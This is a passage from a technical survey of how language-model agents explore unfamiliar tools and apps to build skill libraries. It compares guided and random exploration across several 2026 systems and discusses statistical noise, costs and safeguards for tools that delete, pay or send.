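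The model that proposes these operations must base them on the tutorials, the manual or what is visible in the application. It also compares each proposal with the existing skills and classifies it as a new operation or a variation on a known one. It doesn't have to propose an operation in every direction. Because the search looks for operations missing from the library, it can reach functions the agent has never used, if it can connect them to a verified skill.

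Exploring along these connections expanded the library from 467 verified skills to 997 over seven rounds, and an eighth round added none. TeXstudio, a document editor, gained no new skills after the second round, when it had 55. ChimeraX and the calculator KAlgebra were still gaining skills in the seventh. As the library grew, GPT-5.5's average success rate on tasks in the six applications rose from 29.92% to 48.19%.

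Later rounds varied in value. In GRASS GIS, a mapping program, the sixth round raised the success rate from 36.27% to 49.02%, so stopping after the fifth would have missed a large gain. In KAlgebra, the agent gained another 40 skills after the fifth round, but its success rate did not change. The extra skills may help with tasks outside the test, but they may also overlap with skills the agent already had.

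Running out of new skills is not the same as having covered the application. TeXstudio may have many functions beyond those 55 skills.

Another gap is that the system never retries a candidate after three failed attempts. Suppose the agent can't download a receipt because it doesn't yet know how to find a subscription ID. If it learns that skill two rounds later, it still won't retry the download. Backward exploration doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from skills that work and looks for what they need. A record of failure-prone tools, like SkillX's, would give the agent a reason to retry failed candidates.

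### Choosing between the signals

A developer with a full list of tools can combine these signals, since they are useful at different stages. TASA's rule of trying untried tools first is an easy way to call every tool once. After that, error rates are a better guide to which tools or pairs of tools need practice, and a memory of past requests can help vary that practice. Signals of forgetting are worth adding only if the agent or its skill library keeps changing.

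| Signal | Target | Can it reach a never-called tool? | Blind spot | System |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use count that hides popular tools | Rarely used tools | Yes, but the agent may not call it | Whether past calls worked | TimeClaw, Liu and colleagues |
| Use count that selects the next tool | Untried tools, then sometimes the least used | Yes, if it suits the current strategy | Tools for strategies the model never chooses | TASA, Li and colleagues |
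| Forgetting | Tasks the agent recently solved and now fails | Only by way of related operations | Tasks it has never solved | CoEvolve, Yang and colleagues |
| Boundary | Tasks with mixed results | Only by chance | Tasks it always fails | CoEvolve, Yang and colleagues |
| Error rate for pairs | Similar or dependent tools that cause mistakes | Yes, if it has a link | Tools without links | ToolExpNet, Zhang and colleagues |
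| Rarity | Uncommon patterns of action | No, the pattern must have occurred | Anything with a count of zero | CoEvolve, Yang and colleagues |
| Memory of past requests | New uses of each tool | Yes, by going through the full list | Combinations of tools | Simulated trial and error, Wang, Fang and colleagues |
| Memory of past actions | Actions untried in similar states | Yes, once the action is available | Repetition across environments | CuES, Mai and colleagues |
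| Closeness to known skills | Operations related to a verified skill | Yes, if there is a connection | Isolated functions and failed candidates | *TutorialGUI* |

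## Does guided exploration beat random exploration?

A signal can lead an agent to tools it would not otherwise have tried without making it better at its tasks. To show that guidance helps, a developer has to compare it with the same amount of random exploration. SkillX and CoEvolve both make this comparison on tool-use benchmarks. Guided exploration does better in both, but chance could account for much of the difference. The clearest advantage appears in later tests that measure how much of an app an explorer reaches.

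### Skill counts in SkillX

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of expanding their skill library: AgentEvolver's random exploration and their own guided version. Guided exploration produced "substantially more novel skills", though they plot this result without giving numbers in the text. They explain that random exploration kept rediscovering skills already in the library. They also report that the guided version performed better.

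The number of new skills is only loosely related to tool coverage. Twenty new skills could document twenty neglected tools or combine the same playlist calls in new ways. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of AppWorld's 457 endpoints either library covers. Every functional and atomic skill lists the tools it uses, so counting the distinct tools before and after exploration would show whether guidance had led the agent to neglected ones.

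### Success with and without exploration

SkillX's detailed scores compare guided exploration with no exploration at all. GLM-4.6 built two libraries over three rounds each, one with exploration and one without, and then attempted the test tasks with each library. The table gives Avg@4, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Each task was run four times, giving 672 runs for AppWorld's 168 test tasks and 600 for BFCL-v3's 150.

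| Round | AppWorld, no exploration | AppWorld, exploration | BFCL-v3, no exploration | BFCL-v3, exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.35% (419) | 64.58% (434) | 78.50% (471) | 78.50% (471) |
| 2 | 64.29% (432) | 64.88% (436) | 79.50% (477) | 78.83% (473) |
| 3 | 61.46% (413) | 64.88% (436) | 78.83% (473) | 78.83% (473) |

On AppWorld, exploration added 15 successful runs in the first round, four in the second and 23 in the third. The third-round gap is large because the score without exploration fell, while the score with exploration did not change. The fall may be due to overfitting to the few training tasks. Exploration may have prevented this by supplying new tasks, although a developer could also avoid it by stopping after two rounds.

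On BFCL-v3, exploration did not improve the results in any round, and four fewer runs succeeded with it in the second. In the first and third rounds, the versions with and without exploration had the same number of successful runs and the same Pass@4 scores. Two separate sets of 600 runs would rarely match on both measures, so perhaps exploration added nothing to the library in those rounds and Wang and colleagues reused the results.

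Pass@4 is arguably the better measure of the effect of new tools, because an agent that learns a missing tool should solve some tasks it could never solve before. On AppWorld, exploration raised the number of tasks solved at least once from 140 to 141 in the first round, from 143 to 147 in the second, and from 144 to 149 in the third. These gains are in the expected direction, but even the largest is only five tasks.

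The version with exploration also had more practice. On AppWorld, it got 90 exploration rollouts and further runs on the tasks written from them, while the other version worked only with the 90 training tasks. Even a clear gain therefore wouldn't show whether the neglected tools mattered or any extra practice would have helped as much.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

An agent that attempts the same tasks again with the same library will get a slightly different score. Suppose there are T tasks with m runs each, and the agent succeeds at task i with probability pᵢ. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

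SE = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m ) / T

Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to this sum, and a task it solves half the time adds the most. The reported Avg@4 and Pass@4 give a rough idea of how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) that matches both scores, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for one AppWorld score and about two points for the difference between two scores.

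By that estimate, the AppWorld gains of 2.2, 0.6 and 3.4 points are about 1.2, 0.3 and 1.7 standard errors, below the two or so that researchers usually want before they rule out chance. All three gains are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect, but each round builds on the one before, so they are not independent tests.

The calculation also leaves out the randomness in building the library. GLM-4.6 wrote the skills at a temperature of 0.9 and explored at 1.0, so building the library again from the same 90 tasks would produce different skills. One build might document an endpoint that 12 test tasks need, while another might miss it. Running the same library more times can't measure this variation, so a researcher has to build several libraries with each method and compare the averages.

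A reliable comparison could require building many libraries. If libraries built the same way varied in quality with a standard deviation of two points, and each score had a further 1.4 points of run-to-run noise, detecting a true difference of two points between methods would take about 12 libraries per method, or eight with unlimited runs per library. The two-point standard deviation is an assumption, because Wang and colleagues report only one score for each setting.

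### Stopping when the test score stops improving

The rule for ending the rounds inflates SkillX's scores. Wang and colleagues choose the round that performs best on the test distribution and stop when that performance no longer improves. They describe a training set and a test set for each benchmark, but no third set for deciding which round to use or when to stop. The scores in their main results also match the best rows of the detailed comparison. For GLM-4.6, the best row on AppWorld is the third round with exploration, but the best row on BFCL-v3 is the second round without exploration. SkillX's main BFCL-v3 score therefore matches the score of a library built without exploration.

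Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours libraries that scored well by chance. If three libraries were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score would exceed their true level by about 1.2 points on average. With six libraries, the excess would be about 1.8 points.

That is more than SkillX's lead over ExpeL, its closest competitor with this model. ExpeL, which retrieves past trajectories and written insights, scored 64.14% on AppWorld, five successful runs behind SkillX's 64.88%. On BFCL-v3 it was four runs behind.

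Choosing the best round by test score also makes the effect of exploration look smaller. If each version keeps its best round, exploration leads by 436 successful runs to 432 on AppWorld and trails by 473 to 477 on BFCL-v3. A cleaner procedure would hold out some of AppWorld's 30 training scenarios, choose the round on those, and use the test set once. The three tasks in each scenario are so similar that they would all have to be either held out or used for training.

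SkillX's gains for weaker models are well outside this noise. GLM-4.6's library raised Qwen3-32B from 27.68% to 35.12% on AppWorld and from 53.67% to 63.67% on BFCL-v3. It raised another open model, Kimi K2, from 46.88% to 56.40% on AppWorld but only from 65.17% to 66.83% on BFCL-v3. Wang and colleagues didn't test these models with and without exploration, so the gains don't show that exploration caused them. AWM, an older method, raised Qwen3-32B to 34.45% on AppWorld without exploration, using a library of workflows that GLM-4.6 extracted.

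Stronger models gained less on AppWorld. With GLM-4.6's library, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 61.90% to 64.28% and GPT-4.1 from 66.37% to 66.82%. Both did better with skills they had extracted themselves, reaching 65.48% and 68.60%.

### Random and guided exploration in CoEvolve

Yang and colleagues compared random and guided exploration in training. They trained Qwen3-4B on 100 synthesised tasks, then with further tasks from random exploration, and then with tasks from exploration guided by CoEvolve's three signals. The table also shows the results of removing one signal at a time. The number of solved tasks is in brackets. The BFCL-v3 counts assume 200 tasks, the size of the category that Wang and colleagues split into 50 and 150.

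| Training | AppWorld | BFCL-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.67% (28) | 26.50% (53) |
| Synthesised tasks only | 28.57% (48) | 58.00% (116) |
| With random exploration | 30.36% (51) | 60.50% (121) |
| With guided exploration | 35.71% (60) | 63.00% (126) |
| Guided, without the forgetting signal | 30.36% (51) | 60.00% (120) |
| Guided, without the boundary signal | 33.33% (56) | 61.00% (122) |
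| Guided, without the rare signal | 33.92% (57) | 60.50% (121) |

The trained model solved nine more tasks on AppWorld with guided exploration than with random exploration, and five more on BFCL-v3. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the first 100 synthesised tasks, which the explorer produced without guidance.

On AppWorld, the agent solved nine fewer tasks without the forgetting signal and three fewer without the rare signal. This suggests that failures are a better guide than rarity, and without the forgetting signal, guided exploration did no better than random. The evidence is weaker on BFCL-v3, where the two removals differ by only one task. Rare signals were also the least common kind, so removing them probably eliminated fewer training tasks. Because the rare signal can't flag tools that were never invoked, these results don't test whether seeking out such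 tools helps.

Yang and colleagues report one result per setting, so their results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. They tested at a temperature of 0, so a second test of the same model should give nearly the same score, but a second training run would produce a different model.

Their tests of other settings give some idea of how far scores can move. When they changed the usual ten-step interval between additions of new tasks, the BFCL-v3 scores were:

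| Training steps between additions | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL-v3 score | 62.0% | 58.0% | 63.0% | 57.5% | 58.0% |

Much of this variation may be noise, since there is no obvious reason for five steps to be worse than both two and ten. Three of the five guided versions scored below random exploration's 60.5%. The number of starting tasks mattered even more. With 50 instead of 100, guided exploration reached only 26.79% on AppWorld and 53.00% on BFCL-v3.

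These choices may also have helped the headline scores. The 35.71% on AppWorld in the main comparison matches the run with an interval of five steps, while the run with the standard interval of ten scored 35.12%. The 63.00% on BFCL-v3 matches the run with ten. The difference on AppWorld is only one task, but Yang and colleagues don't mention any similar search for the best settings for random exploration.

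Comparing CoEvolve's agent task by task with one given ordinary training on the synthesised tasks, without further exploration, is more informative than comparing their totals. On AppWorld, CoEvolve's agent solved 28 tasks that the other agent failed, and the other agent solved 16 that CoEvolve's failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time. On BFCL-v3 the split was 20 to 10 in CoEvolve's favour, which is about as likely. The chance of both results together would be between 1% and 2% if the agents were equally good, so CoEvolve probably beats training without exploration.

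Guided exploration's lead over random exploration is less certain. Yang and colleagues give no such breakdown for that comparison. If the guided and random agents disagreed on about as many AppWorld tasks as the agents in the other comparison, a net difference of nine tasks would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

Other results make a general benefit more plausible, although none of these tests included random exploration. CoEvolve beat ordinary training by 1.2 to 7.1 points with all three models on both benchmarks. It also scored higher on the household simulator ALFWorld (82.86% against 77.85%) and on WebShop (80.60 against 75.00), where the score measures how well the chosen product matches the request.

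Yang and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came simply from using a strong explorer. They repeated the BFCL-v3 experiment with three explorers, running each with and without feedback from the agent being trained.

| Explorer | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen-Max | 58.0% | 63.0% |

Feedback helped every explorer, by 3.5 to 5.5 points. Replacing the weakest explorer with the strongest helped about as much, and Qwen-Max without feedback did better than Qwen3-4B with it. For a developer with a weak explorer, upgrading the model may be as worthwhile as building a system of feedback signals.

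AppWorld's Test-Challenge tasks, which all need Amazon or Gmail, would be the best place to compare guided and random exploration. CoEvolve raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on these tasks from 7.91% to 17.03%, but the baseline was the untrained model, not random exploration.

### Tool coverage in TimeClaw

Liu and colleagues directly measured tool use in TimeClaw, the time-series agent that hides popular tools during exploration. They used four kinds of task: forecasting, predicting a stock-market indicator, relating news to prices, and classifying past trends. The tool coverage rate is the share of visible tools that the agent has called by a given point in its exploration. The top-five share is the proportion of all calls that go to the five most-used tools. Both measures improved, but Liu and colleagues report the values only as curves.

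Part of this is bound to happen, because an agent can't call a hidden tool. Its favourites will receive a smaller share of the calls even if it learns nothing from the alternatives. The coverage rate has a similar problem if "visible" means visible to the sub-agent making the calls. Suppose an agent with 20 tools calls five of them, for a coverage of 25%. If the system then hides ten tools and the agent calls four of the remaining ten, coverage rises to 40%, although the agent has used fewer tools. Dividing by the full toolset would avoid this.

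Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the added coverage improves the answers. In a comparison using GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, TimeClaw had the best result on 27 of 30 measures. On four tasks, they separated the effect of having tools from the effect of what the agent had learned during exploration. On short weather forecasts, GPT-5.4's mean squared error was 14.2 by itself, 13.1 with TimeClaw's tools, and 10.7 with both the tools and the learned experience. All of that experience came from exploration with popular tools sometimes hidden. There was no version that explored with every tool visible, so the contribution of hiding tools is unknown.

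### Choosing actions in desktop software

Solodko and Wagle (2026), in *SCREENSEARCH*, tested several ways of choosing what to try next in Windows applications. Their system, ScreenSearch, clicks and types in an app and records every distinct screen it reaches. For each possible action a on the current screen, it computes

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + nₐ)

Here Q(a) is the average reward the action has earned so far, P(a) is a prior estimate of how promising it looks, N is the number of actions already tried on this screen, and nₐ is how many of those were a. The system takes the action with the highest score. An action that looks promising but has rarely been tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks each time the system tries it. An action earns reward for reaching a new screen, finding a new transition between screens, or moving from a screen where the same action gives inconsistent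 results to a more predictable one.

The main test is well controlled because every method had the same starting points and candidate actions. It used 50 starting points in each of Notepad, File Explorer and the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, with 50 actions from each starting point. The table gives the average number of new screens per starting point.

| Method | New screens |
| --- | --- |
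| Greedy: always the most promising action | 0.10 |
| ScreenSearch, full reward | 1.57 |
| Reward for novelty only | 1.43 |
| Reward for reaching more predictable screens only | 1.05 |
| No reward, only the prior and the counts | 2.23 |
| Full reward, all actions equally promising at first | 4.73 |

Using the record of past tries worked far better than ignoring it, as the greedy method does. But the greedy method is a very weak baseline because it can make the same choice every time it returns to a screen. It revisited known screens in 99.8% of its steps. The test doesn't include a method that chooses at random.

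The last row matters more for neglected tools. ScreenSearch found three times as many new screens when it started without a prior about which actions looked promising. The prior kept the explorer on plausible but familiar paths, much as a language model's habits do in tool use. Solodko and Wagle caution that the version without a prior also spent more time on screens with inconsistent results, and a new screen isn't necessarily useful.

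The paper reports the opposite result for the building of its full collection of about a million screenshots, where the prior raised the share of new screens from 1.74% to 4.10%. It describes this comparison as less controlled than the main test. The two percentages also match the paper's rates for PowerPoint and Word, so the comparison may be between two applications rather than between exploration with and without the prior.

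Adding a reward for leaving unpredictable screens to the novelty reward helped little. The system found 1.57 new screens, compared with 1.43 for novelty alone, and fewer new transitions. A separate experiment suggests why. The system had to type a word that depended on the hidden contents of the clipboard. Pasting the contents and undoing the paste raised its accuracy from 50% to 100%. Opening and closing a menu led to an equally predictable screen, but accuracy stayed at 50% because the menu revealed nothing about the clipboard.

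A small language model without any of this machinery competed well with ScreenSearch. From three starting points in Notepad, GPT-5.4 mini reached an average of 13.7 distinct screens within 50 steps, compared with 10 for ScreenSearch with no prior and 14.3 with a prior learned from earlier runs. Solodko and Wagle acknowledge that three starting points are too few to rank the methods, but the result is a reason not to assume that a recent model needs a formula to explore well.

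### Later comparisons with equal budgets

Guidance has its clearest advantage in *SEE* (2026), which measures coverage against a fixed list of the core functions in the official documentation of DingTalk, a workplace app. It counts the steps each explorer needed to reach a given share of those functions. The structured explorer keeps a map of the screens it has found and how they connect. A dash means the explorer didn't reliably reach the target within its budget.

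| Functions covered | Random actions | Language model alone | Structured exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 105 steps | 55 steps | 59 steps |
| 60% | – | 375 steps | 208 steps |
| 80% | – | – | 397 steps |

The middle column, where a language model explores without guidance, corresponds to what SkillX calls random exploration. At first, the model reaches the easy functions slightly faster than the structured explorer. Keeping a record helps only later, when the remaining functions are ones the model doesn't find by habit. A benchmark score after a short exploration could therefore miss the benefit entirely. However, the test covers only one app, and the structured explorer uses a map of screens, while SkillX uses a record of which tools failed.

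*OPINE-World* (2026) compares methods in 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to work out the rules of each game by playing, with 400 actions allowed per game. The full system, which directs exploration towards what its model of the game gets wrong, cleared 141 of 183 levels, compared with 115 without that guidance. A third version, also without guidance, replaced a tenth of its planned action sequences with blind moves towards a random object and cleared 106. The 26-level gain from guidance is large, and the guidance is based on errors, as in SkillX and CoEvolve. But a wasted move can have consequences in a game that it usually doesn't have in a sandbox of apps.

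Too much focus can also hurt performance. *RSIAgent* (2026) tested an agent on four desktop tasks, such as repairing a spreadsheet and editing audio. The average score was 74.5% after broad exploration followed by deeper practice, 65.5% after broad exploration alone, and 56.5% after deep practice alone. On two of the tasks, the agent scored lower after deep practice alone than with no exploration. Four tasks are too few to prove much, but a system that practices with failing tools before exploring broadly could have the same problem.

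The later work reports how many tools the agents called, but not how many random exploration would have reached with the same effort. The trajectories in *Davinci-Tool*'s training data call 2,260 of the 4,672 tool names that the agents could see, or 48%. The trajectories from coverage-guided exploration of existing software call 350.

Guidance may also help better models less. With no record of earlier runs, Claude Opus 4.5 found about nine in ten of the checkpoints in Ye and colleagues' text simulators, while Qwen3-4B, the model in CoEvolve's comparison, missed most of them. A toolset of several hundred endpoints presumably leaves even a strong model more to find, but the gains measured with small models from 2025 don't reliably predict how much guidance would help it.

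The result can also depend on whether the budget is measured in steps or time. *SEE* and *OPINE-World* count steps, so a random click uses as much of the budget as a carefully reasoned one. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) instead gives every method 600 seconds per app and repeats each run three times. Equal time favours the random tester, which can try many inputs while a language model generates one. The paper also bars the language models from falling back on random input when a call fails, which would blur the comparison.

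## What does exploring more tools cost?

Exploration uses computing time and tokens even when the agent learns nothing. Some tools the agent tries can also send messages, delete files or spend money.

### Training time and rollouts

In CoEvolve, exploration is part of the feedback stage, which Yang and colleagues timed.

| Benchmark | One round of feedback | Total training time | Share spent on feedback |
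| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | 811 seconds | 100,596 seconds (27.9 hours) | 9.67% |
| BFCL-v3 | 480 seconds | 45,144 seconds (12.5 hours) | 12.76% |

The figures imply 12 rounds on each benchmark. Feedback added 10.7% to the time taken by the rest of the training on AppWorld and 14.6% on BFCL-v3.

That is a small addition to a run that already takes half a day or more, but the figures cover only time. The explorer, Qwen3-Max, is far larger than the 4-billion-parameter model in training, and its tokens are a separate expense. More frequent exploration would also increase feedback's share of the run. If Yang and colleagues added tasks every five training steps on BFCL-v3 instead of every ten, and each round still took 480 seconds, feedback would take 3.2 hours, or 23% of a longer run. The extra time would not have helped, because their agent scored lower with the five-step interval.

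Wang and colleagues report how many tokens and steps an agent uses with the finished SkillX library, but not how many it took to build the library. Their settings give a rough count of the rollouts in one round on AppWorld. The last row assumes that each exploration rollout leads to one new task, which the agent then attempts four times, as it does each seed task.

| Stage | Rollouts |
| --- | --- |
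| 90 seed tasks, four runs each | 360 |
| Exploration, one rollout per seed task | 90 |
| 90 new tasks, four runs each | 360 |

Exploration accounts for only 90 of these 810 rollouts, but the runs on new tasks depend on it, and together they make up 56% of the total. Three full rounds would take 2,430 rollouts, including 1,080 seed runs. These counts exclude GLM-4.6's work extracting, merging and filtering the skills. But a developer builds the library only once, and other models can use it too.

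### Probing tools before any task

An agent can use fewer resources by skipping the skills and only recording what each tool returns. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lightweight Tool Probing*. Documentation usually explains how to call a tool but often doesn't show what it returns, which the next call may depend on. An agent that has seen a list of subscriptions, for example, knows what a subscription ID looks like and where to get one.

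Before the agent gets a task, a model reads the documentation and proposes things to find out, such as what a tool requires or how it fails. It then tries the tools in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment that resets before each episode. For each call, the system stores the tool's name, the call, the raw response and a short description. During a task, a program searches these records at every step and shows the agent up to three responses, totaling at most 1,800 characters. It leaves out error messages so the agent doesn't copy a failed call. It also warns the agent that IDs from the sandbox won't work in the real task.

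On BFCL-v3's 800 multi-turn tasks, probing took 80 episodes and 8.18 million tokens, about as many as the agent would use on 61 ordinary tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, then solved 398 tasks instead of 334. Including the probing, it used 9% more tokens than it did without help.

Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new set of records, which took 5.14 million tokens to produce, and ran the tasks three times. The average success rate rose from 37.04% to 43.33%, a gain of 6.29 points (95% interval 4.17 to 8.42). This time total token use was slightly lower than without probing, 256.8 million against 259.6 million, because the agent used fewer tokens per task.

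In the first experiment, EasyTool and Gecko/GATS were about as accurate as probing (the differences were not significant, p = .47 and .54) but used more tokens. EasyTool, which condenses documentation into short instructions, used 2.02 times as many tokens as the unaided agent. Gecko/GATS, which refines calls in a simulator, used 5.21 times as many.

Whether probing saves tokens depends on how many tasks share the records. If preparation costs P tokens and each task then costs e₁ tokens instead of e₂, it pays for itself after

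T = P / (e₂ − e₁)

tasks. EasyTool used about 158,000 tokens per task and probing about 105,000, so the 5.14 million tokens of preparation pay for themselves after roughly 97 tasks. Against Gecko/GATS, they do so by the 15th.

On AppWorld, probing raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 13.33% (78 of 585 tasks) to 20.85% (122 tasks). Mao and colleagues don't measure how much more preparation a larger set of tools requires. They used ten episodes for each of BFCL-v3's eight domains. At the same rate, AppWorld's nine apps would take 90 episodes, which equals SkillX's exploration budget. Each episode would have to try about five new endpoints to reach them all.

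Probing also has drawbacks besides using more tokens. In the first BFCL-v3 experiment, the agent solved 121 tasks with probing that it had failed without it, but failed 58 that it had solved without it. Probing helped some stronger models less, adding only 1.63 points for Qwen3.5-397B. Mao and colleagues also trained four smaller models on successful runs that had used the records. Three of them then scored 3 to 5 points lower when given records during the test, perhaps because they had already learned most of what the records contained and the extra text interfered with the task.

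How the system stores the results also matters. Faithful summaries worked about as well as raw responses, though writing them took another pass by a model. Short notes that the model wrote while probing did not improve scores. Qwen3-8B scored 35.67% with them and 36.42% with no help. A system that compresses its results too early can lose the benefit of the exploration it has already done.

### Learning about a tool when a task needs it

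Probing in advance assumes that later tasks will use the same tools. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) studied what to do when they don't. One of their tests, based on BFCL, has 150 tasks, each with its own small set of tools. The researchers removed the tools' descriptions and replaced the function names with meaningless ones.

The ToolObserver method lets the agent attempt the task with whatever documentation it has. A second model, which doesn't see the correct answer, reads the record of the attempt, including any error messages, and rewrites the tool descriptions. The agent tries again with the new descriptions, and the cycle repeats until the second model makes no more changes. That took between two and four rounds on average.

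When GPT-5 started with only the meaningless names, it reached 80% accuracy with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an older method that tests every tool separately before starting on the tasks. Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens on this testing, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver used on exploration. When the tools came with better documentation, the ratio fell to as little as 3.5. These savings apply only to tools that the agent first encounters during the test.

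ToolObserver was less successful with tools whose behaviour is hard to describe. In a chess test, the agent chose at each turn among several chess programs, each best at a different stage of the game. GPT-5 picked the best program 23.5% of the time without help, 40.1% with ToolObserver and 64.4% with perfect documentation. In a test that required combining several search tools, with a general search tool also available, ToolObserver raised accuracy only from 21.8% to 22.1%, while perfect documentation raised it to 27.8%. For both tests, ToolObserver also needed training tasks with known answers.

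ToolObserver learns only from tools the agent calls, so it can leave a neglected tool undocumented. Play2Prompt tests every tool but can still describe one poorly. In another chess test, it wrote a vague description of the strongest program and a clear one of the second strongest, and the agent kept choosing the second. A log of calls would show that the agent neglected the strongest program, but the agent would have no reason to use that program without a better description.

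### When to try every tool once

Play2Prompt's testing was expensive per task because each set of tools was used for only one task. Mao and colleagues spent more on preparation in total, but spread it over 800 tasks that used the same tools. Trying everything in advance makes sense when many tasks will share a toolset, while learning tools as needed makes more sense when the agent may never see them again.

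With a shared toolset, a developer must still decide whether to choose targets carefully. Mao and colleagues tested several simpler versions of their method in two runs each. The unaided agent scored 36.94% in these runs.

| Version | Success rate | Share of the gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 44.31% | 100% |
| Functions picked at random, with no goals | 43.06% | 83% |
| Half the episodes, spread over all eight domains | 41.00% | 55% |
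| Half the episodes, limited to four domains | 38.00% | 14% |
| One record per function | 41.38% | 60% |

Picking functions at random worked nearly as well as following the model's goals, and the difference could easily be chance. Covering all the domains mattered much more than how the functions were chosen. Storing only one response per function lost 40% of the gain, so calling each tool once is a good start but often isn't enough.

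Neither version used a record of past failures to choose its targets, so the comparison doesn't test SkillX's approach directly. A simple calculation shows when such a record is worth having. Suppose there are N tools, of which U are neglected, and one trial costs c tokens on average. Trying everything costs Nc. Trying only the neglected tools costs Uc + R, where R is the cost of finding out which ones they are. Trying everything is therefore cheaper when

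(N − U)c < R

For an agent with 40 tools, 30 of them neglected, a record saves ten trials, too few to justify running hundreds of seed tasks for the record alone. In AppWorld, if only 142 of the 457 endpoints were neglected, the record would save 315 trials. SkillX needs its seed runs anyway to extract skills, so R is little more than the work of counting calls.

Trying every tool has an advantage that the formula leaves out, which is that the agent can recheck tools the record wrongly treats as reliable. This approach works best when calls use few resources, the environment resets easily, and a tool needs little setup to return something useful. If each trial needs a login, a valid ID and some existing data, c rises and choosing which tools to try becomes more worthwhile.

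### Wasted and useful calls during a task

Exploring in advance won't prevent every failed call, and training the agent to make fewer of them can backfire in apps it hasn't seen. Fang and colleagues found this when they compared GRPO with MatchTIR, which rewards matching a reference solution.

The paper's own method, ToolCompass, adds a second training objective to GRPO. A language model first sorts the tools into classes by what they do, such as searching, deleting or sending. During training, the objective makes the agent's internal representations of calls in the same class more similar, even across apps, and those of calls in different classes less similar. Experience with one tool should then carry over to similar tools in other apps. Training takes less than 1% longer than with GRPO alone, and running the trained agent adds no overhead.

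The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, and the average number of calls per task in the unfamiliar apps. A useful trial is an exploratory call that reveals something new and relevant, even if it returns an error.

| Training | Success, familiar apps | Success, unfamiliar apps | Calls per task | Useful trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 58.33% | 56.83% | 31.55 | 10.47 |
| MatchTIR | 69.05% | 53.96% | 20.87 | 4.21 |
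| ToolCompass | 70.63% | 64.75% | 26.51 | 12.61 |

MatchTIR cut total calls by a third but useful trials by 60%. ToolCompass made fewer calls than GRPO but more useful trials, because it reduced the unproductive ones from 12.75 to 4.07 per task. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, ToolCompass reached 70.02% in the unfamiliar apps, about nine points above GRPO.

A language model sorted the calls, and its labels matched the reviewed human labels on 86% of a sample of 200 calls. That agreement is good enough for measuring differences this large, but not for judging individual calls.

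In one task, the agent has to buy earbuds on Amazon and choose the cheaper of two ways to gift-wrap them. The agent trained with MatchTIR stopped after 15 calls without trying to check out. The agent trained with GRPO found the cheaper wrapping but wasted 16 of its 35 calls, many on reviews and unrelated records, and ran out of turns. ToolCompass's agent completed the order in 29 calls, five of them unproductive.

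The GRPO and ToolCompass agents both first tried to place the order with made-up IDs, using 1 for both the payment card and the address. AppWorld rejected the call because neither ID belonged to the user, and the agents then looked up the real ones. The call counted as a useful trial. In a real shop, guessed IDs that did belong to the user could have charged the wrong card or sent the parcel to an old address.

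### Tools that delete, pay or send

Experience-guided exploration makes accidents like this more likely because it sends the agent to tools it has avoided or hasn't needed. An agent that explores by habit may keep calling playlist tools and never call the one that closes the account, while an agent given a list of never-invoked tools could call it in the first rollout.

SkillX avoids the problem by exploring in benchmarks, where all the users are fictional. A developer working with real services needs other protection, and each kind limits what the agent can learn.

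Resetting the environment after each episode, as in Mao and colleagues' sandbox, lets the agent delete a file to see what happens, then start again with the file restored. But a reset covers only what the developer controls, so it can't recall an email that has already reached someone. The agent also won't discover effects that would appear only after the reset, such as a subscription renewing next month or a scheduled message failing to go out.

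Payments and messages sent from simulated accounts don't reach real people. The agent can learn which parameters a payment needs and what a successful one returns. It can't learn about anything missing from the simulation, such as a bank's fraud checks, a limit on daily transfers, or complaints from a colleague who was emailed by mistake.

Read-only access lets the agent search and list but not change anything, which makes it the easiest way to explore a real account safely. But it rules out many kinds of action. Fang and colleagues sort AppWorld's endpoints into 14 classes, and only three consist purely of looking things up or checking them. A strict limit could block logging in and even the Spotify receipt endpoint, which saves a file. The agent also couldn't create a test playlist and then practise deleting it. Private data can still leak if the agent copies what it reads into a search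 query or sends it to an outside model.

When a person must approve each risky call, the agent can learn from the calls that go ahead, but not what a refused call would have returned. Approval is also slow. If each of SkillX's 90 exploration rollouts included five calls that needed approval, and a person took 30 seconds over each, the checking would take nearly four hours, longer than all of CoEvolve's feedback rounds on AppWorld. Someone who has approved 400 harmless calls may also not check the next one carefully.

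Refused or blocked calls need their own label in the record. If the system logs them as failures, the tool looks failure-prone and the explorer comes back to it. If the system doesn't log them, the tool looks untried, and the explorer also comes back to it.

Yang and colleagues recommend human oversight and auditing in safety-critical settings before CoEvolve's new tasks enter training. This would stop the agent from practising a harmful task, but the explorer would already have acted in the environment, so a developer would need a separate check on the explorer's tool calls.

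Fang and colleagues' classes, though designed for training, could help with this. A developer could let the agent use search tools freely, confine deletion to a sandbox, and require approval for sending messages or transferring money. The developer would need to check the labels, since one wrong label could let a payment through without approval.

### Learned limits on when to use a skill

A skill that was safe during exploration may be unsafe in another situation. SkillX's filters check whether a skill's calls are valid, not whether the user would allow them, so a skill that submits someone's personal data without asking could pass. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarness*, store limits on use along with the skill itself. (This is a different team from SkillCraft's.)

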